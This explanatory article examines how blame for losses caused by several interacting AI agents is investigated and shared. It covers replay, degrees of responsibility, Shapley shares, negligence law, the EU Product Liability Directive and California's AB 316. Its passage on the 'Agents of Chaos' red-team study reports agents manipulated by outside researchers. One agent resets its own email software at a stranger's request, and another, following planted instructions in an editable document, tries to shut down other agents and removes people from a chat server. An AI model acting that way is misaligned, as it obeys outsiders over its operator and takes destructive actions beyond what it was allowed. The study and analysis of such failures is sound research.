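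Runs are difficult to repeat exactly because language models generate words partly at random. C might cancel an itinerary in one run and ask the traveller first in the next. Fixing the random choices isn't enough on a busy server, because processing several requests together slightly changes the arithmetic. Du and Chen got exact repeats by running one request at a time on an otherwise idle machine. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't do this, but it can repeat the run many times. If C cancelled the hotel in 70 of 100 runs with B's purchase and in 5 of 100 without it, the purchase clearly made the loss more likely, though investigators still couldn't prove what C would have done that day without it.

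Even without a language model, a replay can go wrong unnoticed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored each one several times. The restored copies agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 points when the failure rate was 20 per cent. The final scores were the same throughout, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. The saved files had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Before changing anything in a replay, an investigator should therefore compare it with the original run, not just with other replays.

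The investigator also has to decide how much of the past to change. Suppose C wrongly noted that the traveller no longer needed her hotel, then cancelled it. If the investigator corrects the note but leaves the room cancelled, the result is a situation that could never have occurred. To learn the note's full effect, the investigator has to go back to before the cancellation and restore the booking.

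Investigators can rarely replay events exactly when outside systems were involved. By the time of the investigation, the hotel may have sold the room, the fare may have changed, and the developer may have withdrawn the version of the model that C used. Sending real cancellations again could also harm another guest. A simulated hotel can return the replies from the original log, but if C does something new in the replay, such as asking for a later date, the log contains no reply. The investigator then has to guess how the hotel would have answered, and a wrong guess could make the conclusion wrong.

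An operator may also refuse to hand over its agent's instructions or memory, and a court may not be able to force it to. Without them, the investigator can't restore the agent and has to work from the messages that others received. The investigator can reasonably report a range, as Audita does for deleted entries. If the agency withheld B's records, the investigator could say that B's purchase contributed to the loss but not whether B had seen the rebooking. Records that only the operator knows exist are much harder to allow for.

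Sometimes the investigator can't isolate the cause and should say so. *CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents, uses controlled replay where feasible and changes the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If this doesn't isolate the cause, the failure keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". That prevents developers from, for example, retraining a model to work around a broken tool.

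## How responsibility is divided among the contributors

All three agents helped cause the traveller's $900 loss, but each agent's share of the responsibility also depends on more than causation, usually on what it controlled, what it knew and what its duties were.

### Control, knowledge and duty

A contributor had control if it could have acted differently and doing so would have made a difference to the harm. An agent can't pay for harm or answer for it, so the question is whether its operator had control. The travel agency wrote the instructions for its agent, B, and could have required it to check the airline's record before buying a ticket. If the airline kept that record closed to outsiders, the travel agency had less control and the airline had more.

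Knowledge includes what a contributor should have known, because otherwise operators would benefit from not checking. The traveller's assistant, C, had both itineraries and could have asked what else a cancellation would affect. The airline's agent, A, could hardly have known about a ticket that B hadn't yet bought.

Duty matters most for omissions, because only someone who was supposed to act can fail by not acting. Duty can also excuse an action. Airlines are supposed to rebook stranded passengers, so A did its job by rebooking, even though the loss depended on that as much as on B's purchase.

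*Responsibility of AI Systems* distinguishes between looking ahead to see who will be responsible for an outcome and looking back to see who was. The two are connected, because if operators agree beforehand on who must check what, they will have less to argue about afterwards.

### Many hands, responsibility gaps and groups

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI agents and warns that central oversight of a large network of them may be impossible.

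Thompson's reply was to keep judging people individually. However many colleagues were involved, an official is responsible if his action or omission contributed to the outcome and he didn't act out of excusable ignorance or under compulsion. This works well when each contributor did something wrong, but it doesn't help the traveller much, because each operator can say that its agent behaved reasonably given what it knew. The best remaining complaint is that the companies had earlier let their agents act on the same trips without agreeing on who would rebook.

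In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. Such a machine may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control. If people are responsible only for what they can control, nobody is responsible for that behaviour.

Critics reply that an operator who can't predict a machine still chooses to use it, and can choose where. Even if the agency couldn't have foreseen this particular purchase, it could foresee that an agent with a company card would sometimes buy the wrong thing, and it could have set a spending limit or required refundable tickets. The reply is weaker for harms that nobody had reason to expect even in general terms, and it leaves open how to divide responsibility between the operator and the developer.

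Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, tries to close the gap with the Downstream Principle. Whoever receives a suggestion or a service is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. An agent is therefore responsible for acting on its language model's advice, and its owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. In the traveller's case, the rule awkwardly points towards the victim, because she is the operator of C, which came last and acted on what A and B had done. Being able to refuse justifies holding a recipient responsible only if they also had a fair chance of noticing the problem.

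Mälardalen University's *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?* reports on research by Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic arguing that AI systems must themselves share responsibility. Holding them accountable might help decide which system needs correcting, but it would not get the traveller's $900 back.

Responsibility might also belong to a group. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that an organisation can be responsible in its own right if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand what is at stake, and has control over what it does. Part of their case is that a group can reach decisions that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers will launch a booking agent only if it is both safe and profitable:

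| | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Manager 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on safety and profit separately, it launches the agent even though two of the three managers think it shouldn't. Blaming only the managers would overlook how the company makes decisions.

The main objection to holding a group responsible is that its members could use this to avoid blame. List and Pettit answer that a company's responsibility is in addition to its members' own. A manager who lied about safety tests would still be responsible for the lie.

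Replacing some of the people with software complicates this. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* argues that Boeing can grasp moral matters because its members can, and that adding AI agents wouldn't automatically remove that ability. A group of only AI agents is a harder case. Tomašev and colleagues say that agents can form group agents much as people form corporations, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did assign each other tasks. But such a group has no money and no office to complain to, so responsibility for its actions still has to go to the operators.

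A, B and C don't form a group in List and Pettit's sense. They had no common aim and no way of deciding anything together, so the loss has to be divided among separate contributors.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed a measure of how much an outcome depended on each contributor. The measure is 0 for an action that was not a cause and 1/(k + 1) for one that was, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that action alone would decide the outcome.

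The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, any of the six could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter could decide the result, so k is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6.

In the earlier example of the hotel that cancels rooms at midnight, either B's or C's request was enough on its own. Each request becomes decisive only if the other is removed, so each gets 1/2.

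If the hotel instead acts immediately, B's request at 10:00 cancels the room, and C's request at 10:01 has a degree of responsibility of 0. B's degree is less certain. In a similar example, where two children throw rocks at a bottle, Chockler and Halpern give the child whose rock hits first a degree of 1 if the investigator may imagine the second rock missing for no reason, and 1/2 if they rule out such an odd scenario.

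Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. In the 6–5 election they add up to 6. For the traveller's hotel night, A, B and C each get 1, because any one of them could have prevented the loss. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says the measure has been shown to match how people allocate responsibility, but only qualitatively. It can help rank contributors, but it gives no basis for charging one of them for half the loss.

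The measure also assigns each agent less responsibility as the number of agents grows. If 700 agents all broke into a company and any one of them could have done it alone, each would get only 1/700. That low score would not be a good excuse for someone who ran all 700. Counting operators instead of agents fixes this, since a single operator who could have stopped them all gets 1.

Chockler and Halpern define a second measure, the degree of blame, to account for what an agent knew. It is the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations it considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. If each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, although the one who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and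 the others have 0.

Suppose B thought there was a one-in-five chance that the airline had already rebooked the traveller. Its purchase would waste $600 only in that case, so its degree of blame is 0.2. But if B should have checked the airline's record, and the record showed the new flight, the relevant probability is 1 and so is the degree of blame. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same choice between what an agent believed and what it should have known, using the example of a doctor who doesn't know about a drug's side effects. The calculation is easy once someone has decided what the doctor or B ought to have known.

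### Shapley shares

The Shapley value divides a total among contributors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for sharing the gains of people who work together, but it can also be used to share a loss. In the calculation, contributors join one at a time, and each adds an amount to the loss that depends on who has already joined. A contributor's share is the average of the amounts it adds across all possible orders. These orders are hypothetical and don't depend on who actually acted first.

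For n contributors, let v(S) be the loss when only those in the group S contribute. The share of contributor i is the sum, over all groups S that don't include i, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of contributors in S. The first part is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the part in square brackets is what i then adds.

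Let v(S) be the traveller's loss when the agents in S act without checking and the others check first. If only one of A and B acts without checking, the other notices the new ticket and leaves the trip alone. The traveller then has one itinerary, so C has nothing to cancel and she loses nothing. If the single ticket is B's, this assumes the airline's refund covers the $600. If both A and B act without checking, she loses $600, and if C does too, she loses $900. So v(AB) = 600, v(ABC) = 900, and every other value is 0.

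| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $0 | $600 | $300 |
| A, C, B | $0 | $900 | $0 |
| B, A, C | $600 | $0 | $300 |
| B, C, A | $900 | $0 | $0 |
| C, A, B | $0 | $900 | $0 |
| C, B, A | $900 | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$400** | **$400** | **$100** |

Looking at each loss separately shows more quickly why this division is right. The $600 loss on the ticket required both A and B, so they split it equally. The $300 loss on the hotel night required all three agents, so they split it three ways.

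The but-for test gives very different amounts. If A had checked, the traveller would have lost nothing, so A's but-for loss is $900. The same is true of B, and C's but-for loss is $300. These add up to $2,100 for a loss of $900, because the test counts the same dollars up to three times. In the midnight case the test undercounts instead, assigning nothing to anyone, while the Shapley value assigns $150 each to B and C.

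### What the shares leave out

The formula uses only the losses in v(S). It gives A and B equal shares although A had a duty to rebook the traveller and B could have asked first. C's share is also the same whether it deleted the hotel night by accident or knowingly. Anyone who wants to account for these differences has to do so separately, for example by calculating the causal shares first and then excusing operators who broke no duty. But if every operator is excused, the traveller bears the whole loss. Even if none are excused, she bears C's $100 share because she is its operator, unless C's supplier accepts responsibility for it.

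The baseline matters just as much, because changing it can change each agent's share even when the facts stay the same. The calculation compares what each agent did with what it would have done after checking. But the traveller was arguably entitled to a free rebooking from the airline, and in that case A did what it should have done. If A always rebooks, B's purchase wastes $600 whether or not C makes its mistake, and the $300 hotel night depends on both B and C. B's share is then $600 plus half of $300, or $750. C's share is $150, and A's is nothing.

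Causal theories have a related difficulty when they depend on what is normal, because someone has to choose that baseline. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that considers what is normal, because this is known to influence what people call a cause. Writing the baseline down makes the choice easier to debate.

Shares also depend on how the investigator counts contributors. Suppose the agency had used one agent to choose the ticket and another to pay for it, and the purchase had needed both. The $600 would then be split three ways and the $300 four ways. The agency's two agents would together be responsible for $550, up from $400, although they did the same work as the single agent. Counting operators instead of agents would avoid this, and would also prevent a company from reducing its share by reorganising its software.

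### Shares that discourage good behaviour

A way of dividing blame that looks fair after the harm may still give agents bad incentives when they are deciding how to act. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) show in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that an agent can receive more blame for behaving better when blame is divided using the Shapley value.

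Suppose A sends a passenger's arrival time to an agent that books airport cars, but the time is wrong. A car booked for that time costs nothing extra if the time is correct, but if it is wrong, the passenger misses the car and loses $100. The second agent could instead book a driver who waits, which costs an extra $60 whether or not the time is correct.

If the second agent trusts the time A sent, the loss is $100. The second agent could have saved $40 on its own by booking the waiting driver, but if A had sent the right time, there would have been nothing left to save. The second agent's share is the average of $40 and $0, which is $20, and A's share is $80. If the second agent instead suspects an error and books the waiting driver, the loss falls to $60. It could have done no better on its own, but if A had sent the right time, it could have saved all $60. Its share is now the average of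 $0 and $60, which is $30, so its share rises by $10 even though it reduced the passenger's loss by $40.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem while meeting three other reasonable conditions: the shares add up to the whole loss, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent that contributes nothing gets no share. Their alternative keeps the last two conditions and a weaker protection for good behaviour, but it leaves part of the loss unassigned. That may be acceptable when a company is scoring its agents to improve them, but it would be hard to defend to a traveller waiting for a refund. One solution is to pay her in full and use separate penalties or rewards to influence the operators' behaviour.

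Researchers tested several methods of assigning blame in two simple simulated worlds. In one, four agents earned a reward if enough of them made the right move, and all four made the wrong one. When one correct move would have been enough, the but-for method assigned more total blame than the loss itself. When two were needed, it assigned none, because no agent could have prevented the loss alone. The Shapley method assigned the same total blame in both cases.

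The study also examined cases where investigators have to estimate how the agents behave. Calculating Shapley shares from the best estimate typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. A cautious version, which takes the lowest share consistent with the evidence, never assigned an agent too much blame but left more of the loss unassigned. Operators with incomplete records therefore have to choose between risking an unfair accusation and leaving a victim partly unpaid.

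The experiments used no language models, and the agents all had the same goal. The method also assumes the investigator knows how they could best have behaved. It scores their average performance over time, but the traveller needs an explanation of one bad day. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) comes closer to this by assigning responsibility for specific events in a sequence of decisions.

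### Six agents in a live test

A table of losses is rarely available for real agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let 20 AI researchers interact with six agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to cause failures. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six had email accounts, access to a chat server, persistent memory and broad control of their own virtual machines.

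In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to Ash, an agent operated by someone else, and then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she twice approved resetting its email software, Ash did so and lost access to its mail. The message was still in the online mailbox, and Ash's operator had to set up the software again himself.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the researcher, the agent, the operator, the makers of the agent software or the developer of the model, and they leave the question open. Considering each party's control, knowledge and duty narrows the answer somewhat. The researcher knew she was asking for a drastic step on someone else's system. The operator didn't know about the request, but he could have limited what strangers could ask for. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the software's makers may be at fault for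 giving the agent unrestricted access, but they also list that access among their own choices for the project, so some of the responsibility falls on the people who ran the test.

In another case, a researcher instructed Ash and a second agent, Flux, to keep answering each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The waste was small, but the case is a good test of the formulas. If the investigator counts only the agents, each gets half the responsibility, because the exchange needed both. If the investigator also counts the researcher, each of the three gets a third. Neither result reflects that only the researcher set out to waste resources.

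A third researcher persuaded Ash to follow a set of rules in a document that the researcher could still edit, and later added harmful instructions to it. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server. It also gave the document to another agent without being asked. If that agent had then caused damage, Ash would have contributed to it, but the researcher would have had by far the most knowledge and control.

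The agents could also inform each other. A researcher made the same request to two agents with the same operator, Doug and Mira. Doug refused and Mira complied. After reading Mira's summary of the day, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation, and the two agreed to be more careful. Mira also asked their operator for guidance in their shared channel. After such a warning, an operator has a much weaker excuse if the same trick works again.

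These cases show that such failures can happen, but the study wasn't designed to measure how often. The researchers were trying to cause trouble, the software was at an early stage, and people started most of the agents' actions. Nobody had to negotiate with a stranger over who would pay, so the study doesn't test whether separate operators would accept any particular division.

### German petrol stations

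Pricing software provides evidence from a real market, though the programs were much simpler than today's agents. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

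Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To allow for this, the economists used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations. They found that the software increased margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price.

In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues report that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Software that was merely better at predicting demand should have helped isolated stations too. In markets with just two stations, their 2020 draft found no change in margins if one adopted the software and a 28 per cent increase if both did. That figure is a draft estimate, but the pattern suggests that the harm came from both stations using the software. Clark and Ershov conclude more cautiously that adoption "may have softened competition". The study doesn't prove that any stations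 agreed to raise prices.

Suppose drivers in a town with two stations pay an extra €1,000 a month once both stations use the software. They would pay nothing extra if only one station used it, so the Shapley value assigns €500 to each. The but-for test assigns the full €1,000 to each, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. By all three measures, the stations contributed equally to the harm.

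It is much harder to say what either owner did wrong. Each bought a legal product, set its own prices, and had no control over the rival's purchase, which it may not have known about. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, note that information about firms' pricing software is rarely available. The owners aren't a group in List and Pettit's sense either, because they had no shared way of making decisions.

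Owners' responsibility could grow with time. An owner may see margins rise after a rival changes its pricing. If the owner learns why and keeps the software running, they know much more than an owner who has just installed it. The responsibility gap shrinks as evidence builds up, provided somebody examines that evidence.

If both stations bought from the same company, that company belongs in the calculation too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the possibility of collusion through a shared supplier, with the supplier as the hub and the stations as the spokes. If the price rise needed the supplier and both stations, each would be responsible for a third of the €1,000. But the supplier may deserve a larger share, since it knows which competitors use its product and could test beforehand how two copies behave against each other.

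Even these shares assume that the software raised margins in one particular town. The study can't confirm this because it estimates an average effect over many stations, and margins in that town may have risen for some other reason. The baseline is also open to dispute. Measuring the harm from prices before the software arrived treats those prices as fair, although stations with few competitors may already have been charging more than they could in a competitive market.

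## Who pays under the law

The traveller needs a legal claim to recover her $900, and her contracts are the easiest place to start. The airline promised to carry her and the agency promised to arrange her trip, so she may not have to prove that either was careless. But the terms may limit what she can recover, and the terms for her own assistant, C, may rule out almost any payment. Someone harmed by a stranger's agent usually has no contract with its operator and needs a different kind of claim.

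### Negligence, defective products and an agent's acts

To win a negligence claim, the traveller must show that an operator owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable operator would have, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. She could argue that the agency shouldn't have let its agent, B, buy non-refundable tickets without checking for a rebooking. But many courts don't compensate purely financial losses from negligence unless the two sides had a special relationship. A claim for physical damage, such as a house flooded because of two agents' actions, would be easier to win.

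Product liability makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, often even if they were careful. It rarely covers purely financial losses. American courts disagree about whether software is a product, and *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites an influential summary of US law that applies product liability rules to tangible goods.

Employers must pay for harm their employees cause in the course of their work. An AI agent isn't an employee or a legal person, but a court can reach a similar result by treating the agent's actions as the operator's own. *AB 316* (2025), from the California Senate's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, describes how an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal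 in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that employer-style liability breaks down when one company's agent delegates work to another's, because no person authorised the combination. This overstates the problem, because employers are liable for acts within the scope of a job even if they didn't authorise each one. A court would still have to decide whether the second agent is more like an employee or an independent contractor, whose mistakes the hiring company usually doesn't pay for.

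As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on harm caused by several language-model agents with different operators. The closest decided case involved simpler trading programs. In 2017, a fault at Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, cut off most of the orders on its platform. Quoine's system then automatically closed some customers' positions, and a program run by the trading firm B2C2 sold them ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

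In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing trades made by B2C2's trading program. Because the program followed fixed rules, the judges considered what its programmer had known and expected when deciding whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake. This test would be harder to apply to a language-model agent, whose operator may not have foreseen anything like the trade it made.

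The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its pricing software used competing landlords' private data to help them raise rents. The company agreed to settle in 2025. But the landlords all used one company's product, so the case doesn't establish how the law would treat separate agents that affect each other.

### When one company can't pay

Suppose a court adopts the shares calculated earlier, $400 for the airline, $400 for the agency and $100 for C, but the agency is bankrupt. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the traveller loses the agency's $400. Under joint and several liability, she can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. Some US states use a compromise in which the remaining parties split the unpaid share in proportion to their own shares. These parties include the claimant if she was partly at fault.

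The amount also depends on who is responsible for C. If the traveller, as C's operator, is responsible for C's $100, she can't collect it from anyone.

| Rule | She recovers if C's share is hers | She recovers if C's supplier owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $400 | $500 |
| Joint and several liability | $800 | $900 |
| Others split the unpaid share | $720 | $900 |

The $720 comes from dividing the agency's $400 between the airline and the traveller four to one, the ratio of their own shares. The airline pays an extra $320, and the traveller loses another $80.

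A defendant that has paid more than its share can claim the excess from the others, a right called contribution. If the airline pays the full $900, it can claim $100 from C's supplier and $400 from the agency, although it will probably collect little from a bankrupt company. The traveller gets her money first, and the airline has to find the other operators and prove their part in the harm. This makes sense for harms caused by several agents, because the airline has logs and engineers that the traveller lacks.

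Joint and several liability can be harsh on small contributors. If the traveller sued only C's supplier, it could owe her the full $900, even though its share is $100, and then have to pursue the airline for reimbursement. Large operators worry that claimants will sue them because they can pay, and they might refuse to deal with agents whose operators have no insurance.

Many US states have limited the rule for such reasons. California keeps it for financial losses like the traveller's, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. A few states still bar negligence claims by anyone who was even slightly at fault, so the traveller could lose her whole claim there if the court blamed her for C's mistake.

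American juries usually assign each party a percentage of responsibility after considering how it behaved and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm. Courts don't have to use a formula like the Shapley value. A jury might put 80 per cent on the agency, or it might decide that the airline did nothing wrong by rebooking the traveller. In the second case, she couldn't collect from the airline in negligence even under joint and several liability, which applies only to parties that are liable.

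### When nobody knows which agent did it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in Charles Summers's direction at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. Under the usual rule he would have lost against both, since neither was more likely than not to have hit him. The California Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury.

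This approach would suit a small group of agents whose operators had all been careless. Suppose B and C each wrongly asked the hotel to cancel the traveller's room, only the first request took effect, and the hotel kept no record of which came first. Each operator would then have to prove that its agent's request came second, so both would have a good reason to keep logs. The approach fits less well if one operator took reasonable care, because both hunters had been negligent. It also fits badly if the agent responsible might belong to someone who isn't in court. If all the suspected agents have the same operator, as in the attack on Hugging Face, nobody needs to identify the agent to know which company ran it.

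In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she couldn't identify which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court refused to apply *Summers* because that company might well not be among those she had sued. Instead, it let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took.

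A company with 30 per cent of the market would therefore pay 30 per cent of her damages, although it had probably made either all of the pills in her case or none. Over many similar lawsuits, its total payments should roughly match the harm its pills caused. This works only because the pills were interchangeable, so each carried the same risk.

Agents are rarely interchangeable in this way. If several shops ran identical copies of one agent with the same access to customers' data, and one copy leaked a customer's address, a court might divide the damages by how often each shop's copy had handled that address. But agents built on the same model usually have different instructions, tools and permissions. An agent that can't send messages poses little risk of a leak, however often it runs. *Sindell* wouldn't help the traveller either, because everyone knows what A, B and C did. Many courts have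 refused to apply *Sindell* even to other products.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) makes software a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. A developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that sells the system under its own name, develops one for its own use, or substantially modifies one and puts it back on the market. An airline that only uses an agent it bought generally doesn't count as one. Free and open-source software supplied noncommercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

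A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, such as other devices in a smart home. A manufacturer that can predict which other agents its agent will interact with therefore takes a legal risk if it tests the agent only in isolation.

Suppose one company's agent turns down the heating to save money while another's opens the windows to reduce damp. A pipe freezes and bursts, causing €5,000 of damage. If both agents are defective, the homeowner can claim the full amount from either manufacturer, which can then seek contribution from the other under national law. If only the heating agent is defective, its manufacturer still owes the full €5,000, because a third party's part in the damage doesn't reduce its liability, although fault on the homeowner's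 part can.

The directive also makes a manufacturer and a software firm jointly and severally liable when the manufacturer builds the firm's defective software into its product. A small software firm can get the manufacturer to waive its right to contribution, but the injured person can still sue both.

Homeowners will often lack the evidence to prove a defect. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or failed to meet a mandatory safety rule, which can include a duty to keep logs. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that defect.

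Technical complexity can also make proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

If each of three defective agents is equally likely to have caused some damage, a court may decide that none is a likely cause. The directive has no equivalent of *Summers v. Tice*, although national law may. Germany's civil code, for example, can make each of several possible wrongdoers liable when nobody can tell which one caused the damage.

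The directive wouldn't help the traveller, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the destruction of private data. A data leak by itself isn't covered. The law firm article *Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) describes destroyed data as covered unless the owner used it exclusively for work, but the directive excludes data used even partly for work.

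The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in ordinary liability rules, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Most other claims therefore depend on national law.

### When the directive applies

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that companies first supply or use commercially in the EU after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. But an agent already in use could come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, even by a software update, because it would then count as a new product.

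EU countries had until the same date to write the directive into national law, and many looked likely to miss it. In the autumn, Eversheds Sutherland counted two countries that had finished (Hungary and Croatia), 12 that had started, and 13 that had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft as of 4 December. Claimants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in countries that miss the deadline they may have to rely on existing law, which courts interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

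The national laws also differ. The directive requires proof to be excessively difficult, while Finland and Sweden require only that it be difficult. Germany lets courts order disclosure from companies that haven't been sued, such as suppliers and software providers. In the burst-pipe case, a homeowner suing the maker of the heating agent could also ask for the window agent's records. But the other company may withhold trade secrets, and if it refuses disclosure, the court doesn't presume a defect.

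At a parliamentary hearing in April, law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that Germany had the power to add a rule on disclosure by third parties, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). The directive's preamble weakens this objection because it lists such disclosure among the matters the directive doesn't regulate.

### California's AB 316

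AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Senate analysis found no defendant who had won with that argument, so the law is mainly preventive. Its opponents, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that it would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault, but the final text expressly allows that evidence.

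The airline therefore couldn't argue that its agent, A, had acted on its own, but it could argue that B should have checked before buying a ticket. Srinivasan writes that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. The law's wording suggests that all three do.

AB 316 does not specify how to divide the loss among them, so California's existing rules on joint liability and comparative fault would determine who pays. It also creates no new claim, so the traveller would still have to prove negligence or another ground for liability. It is unclear whether a company could reduce its share by blaming an agent with no identifiable owner. The law allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", and a court might decide that an AI agent is neither.

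### Proposals for mandatory traces and for tracing culpability

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log whenever one agent hands work to another. The log would record which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify. She asks legislators to settle how companies share liability, perhaps by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

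The main objection is that agents can cause harm together without handing anything to each other. A and B never exchanged a message, and no agent was coordinating them, so a log of handoffs would not show the conflict. Recording every change to shared bookings would reveal it, but companies would have to keep far more data and give outsiders access to some of it.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a way of tracing culpability through an agent to the people behind it. A court would use the agent's pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for care. It would then map how developers, companies that adapted the model, operators and users influenced each other and the agents. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful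 instruction, so the court would need to examine whose choices made the copying possible.

An agent's behaviour can be poor evidence of what any person intended. The agent may pursue a goal that its developer trained it to avoid and its operator never wanted. A court that attributed the agent's apparent intent to the developer or operator could punish a careful company. Analysing the agent's behaviour would also require experts, whose fees could easily exceed a $900 claim.

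### Insurance and compensation funds

If the agency had insurance covering B's mistakes, the traveller could recover its $400 even under several liability. However, some policies exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the agency would probably need professional liability insurance for a loss like hers.

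The exact wording of an exclusion matters especially for shared harm. If the exclusion applies only to the policyholder's own agents, the airline may still be insured when another company's agent plays the main part, but an exclusion for any claim connected with AI may leave the airline uninsured.

The main objection to relying on insurance is that insurers have little data to set prices with, and one flaw in a popular model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers normally count on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time.

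A compensation fund can pay even if nobody is liable or the liable company is bankrupt. The EU directive allows countries to set up such funds for victims of defective products, preferably without public money. At the German hearing, the national federation of consumer organisations suggested a fund like Germany's travel security fund, if future incidents show a need. Travel companies pay into that fund, which refunds package travel customers when a company goes bankrupt. A similar fund for agents could pay the traveller the agency's missing $400 if its rules covered financial losses.

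Careful operators might object to paying for careless ones. Charging riskier operators more would help, but the fund would need the same data that insurers lack.

### Agents without an identifiable owner

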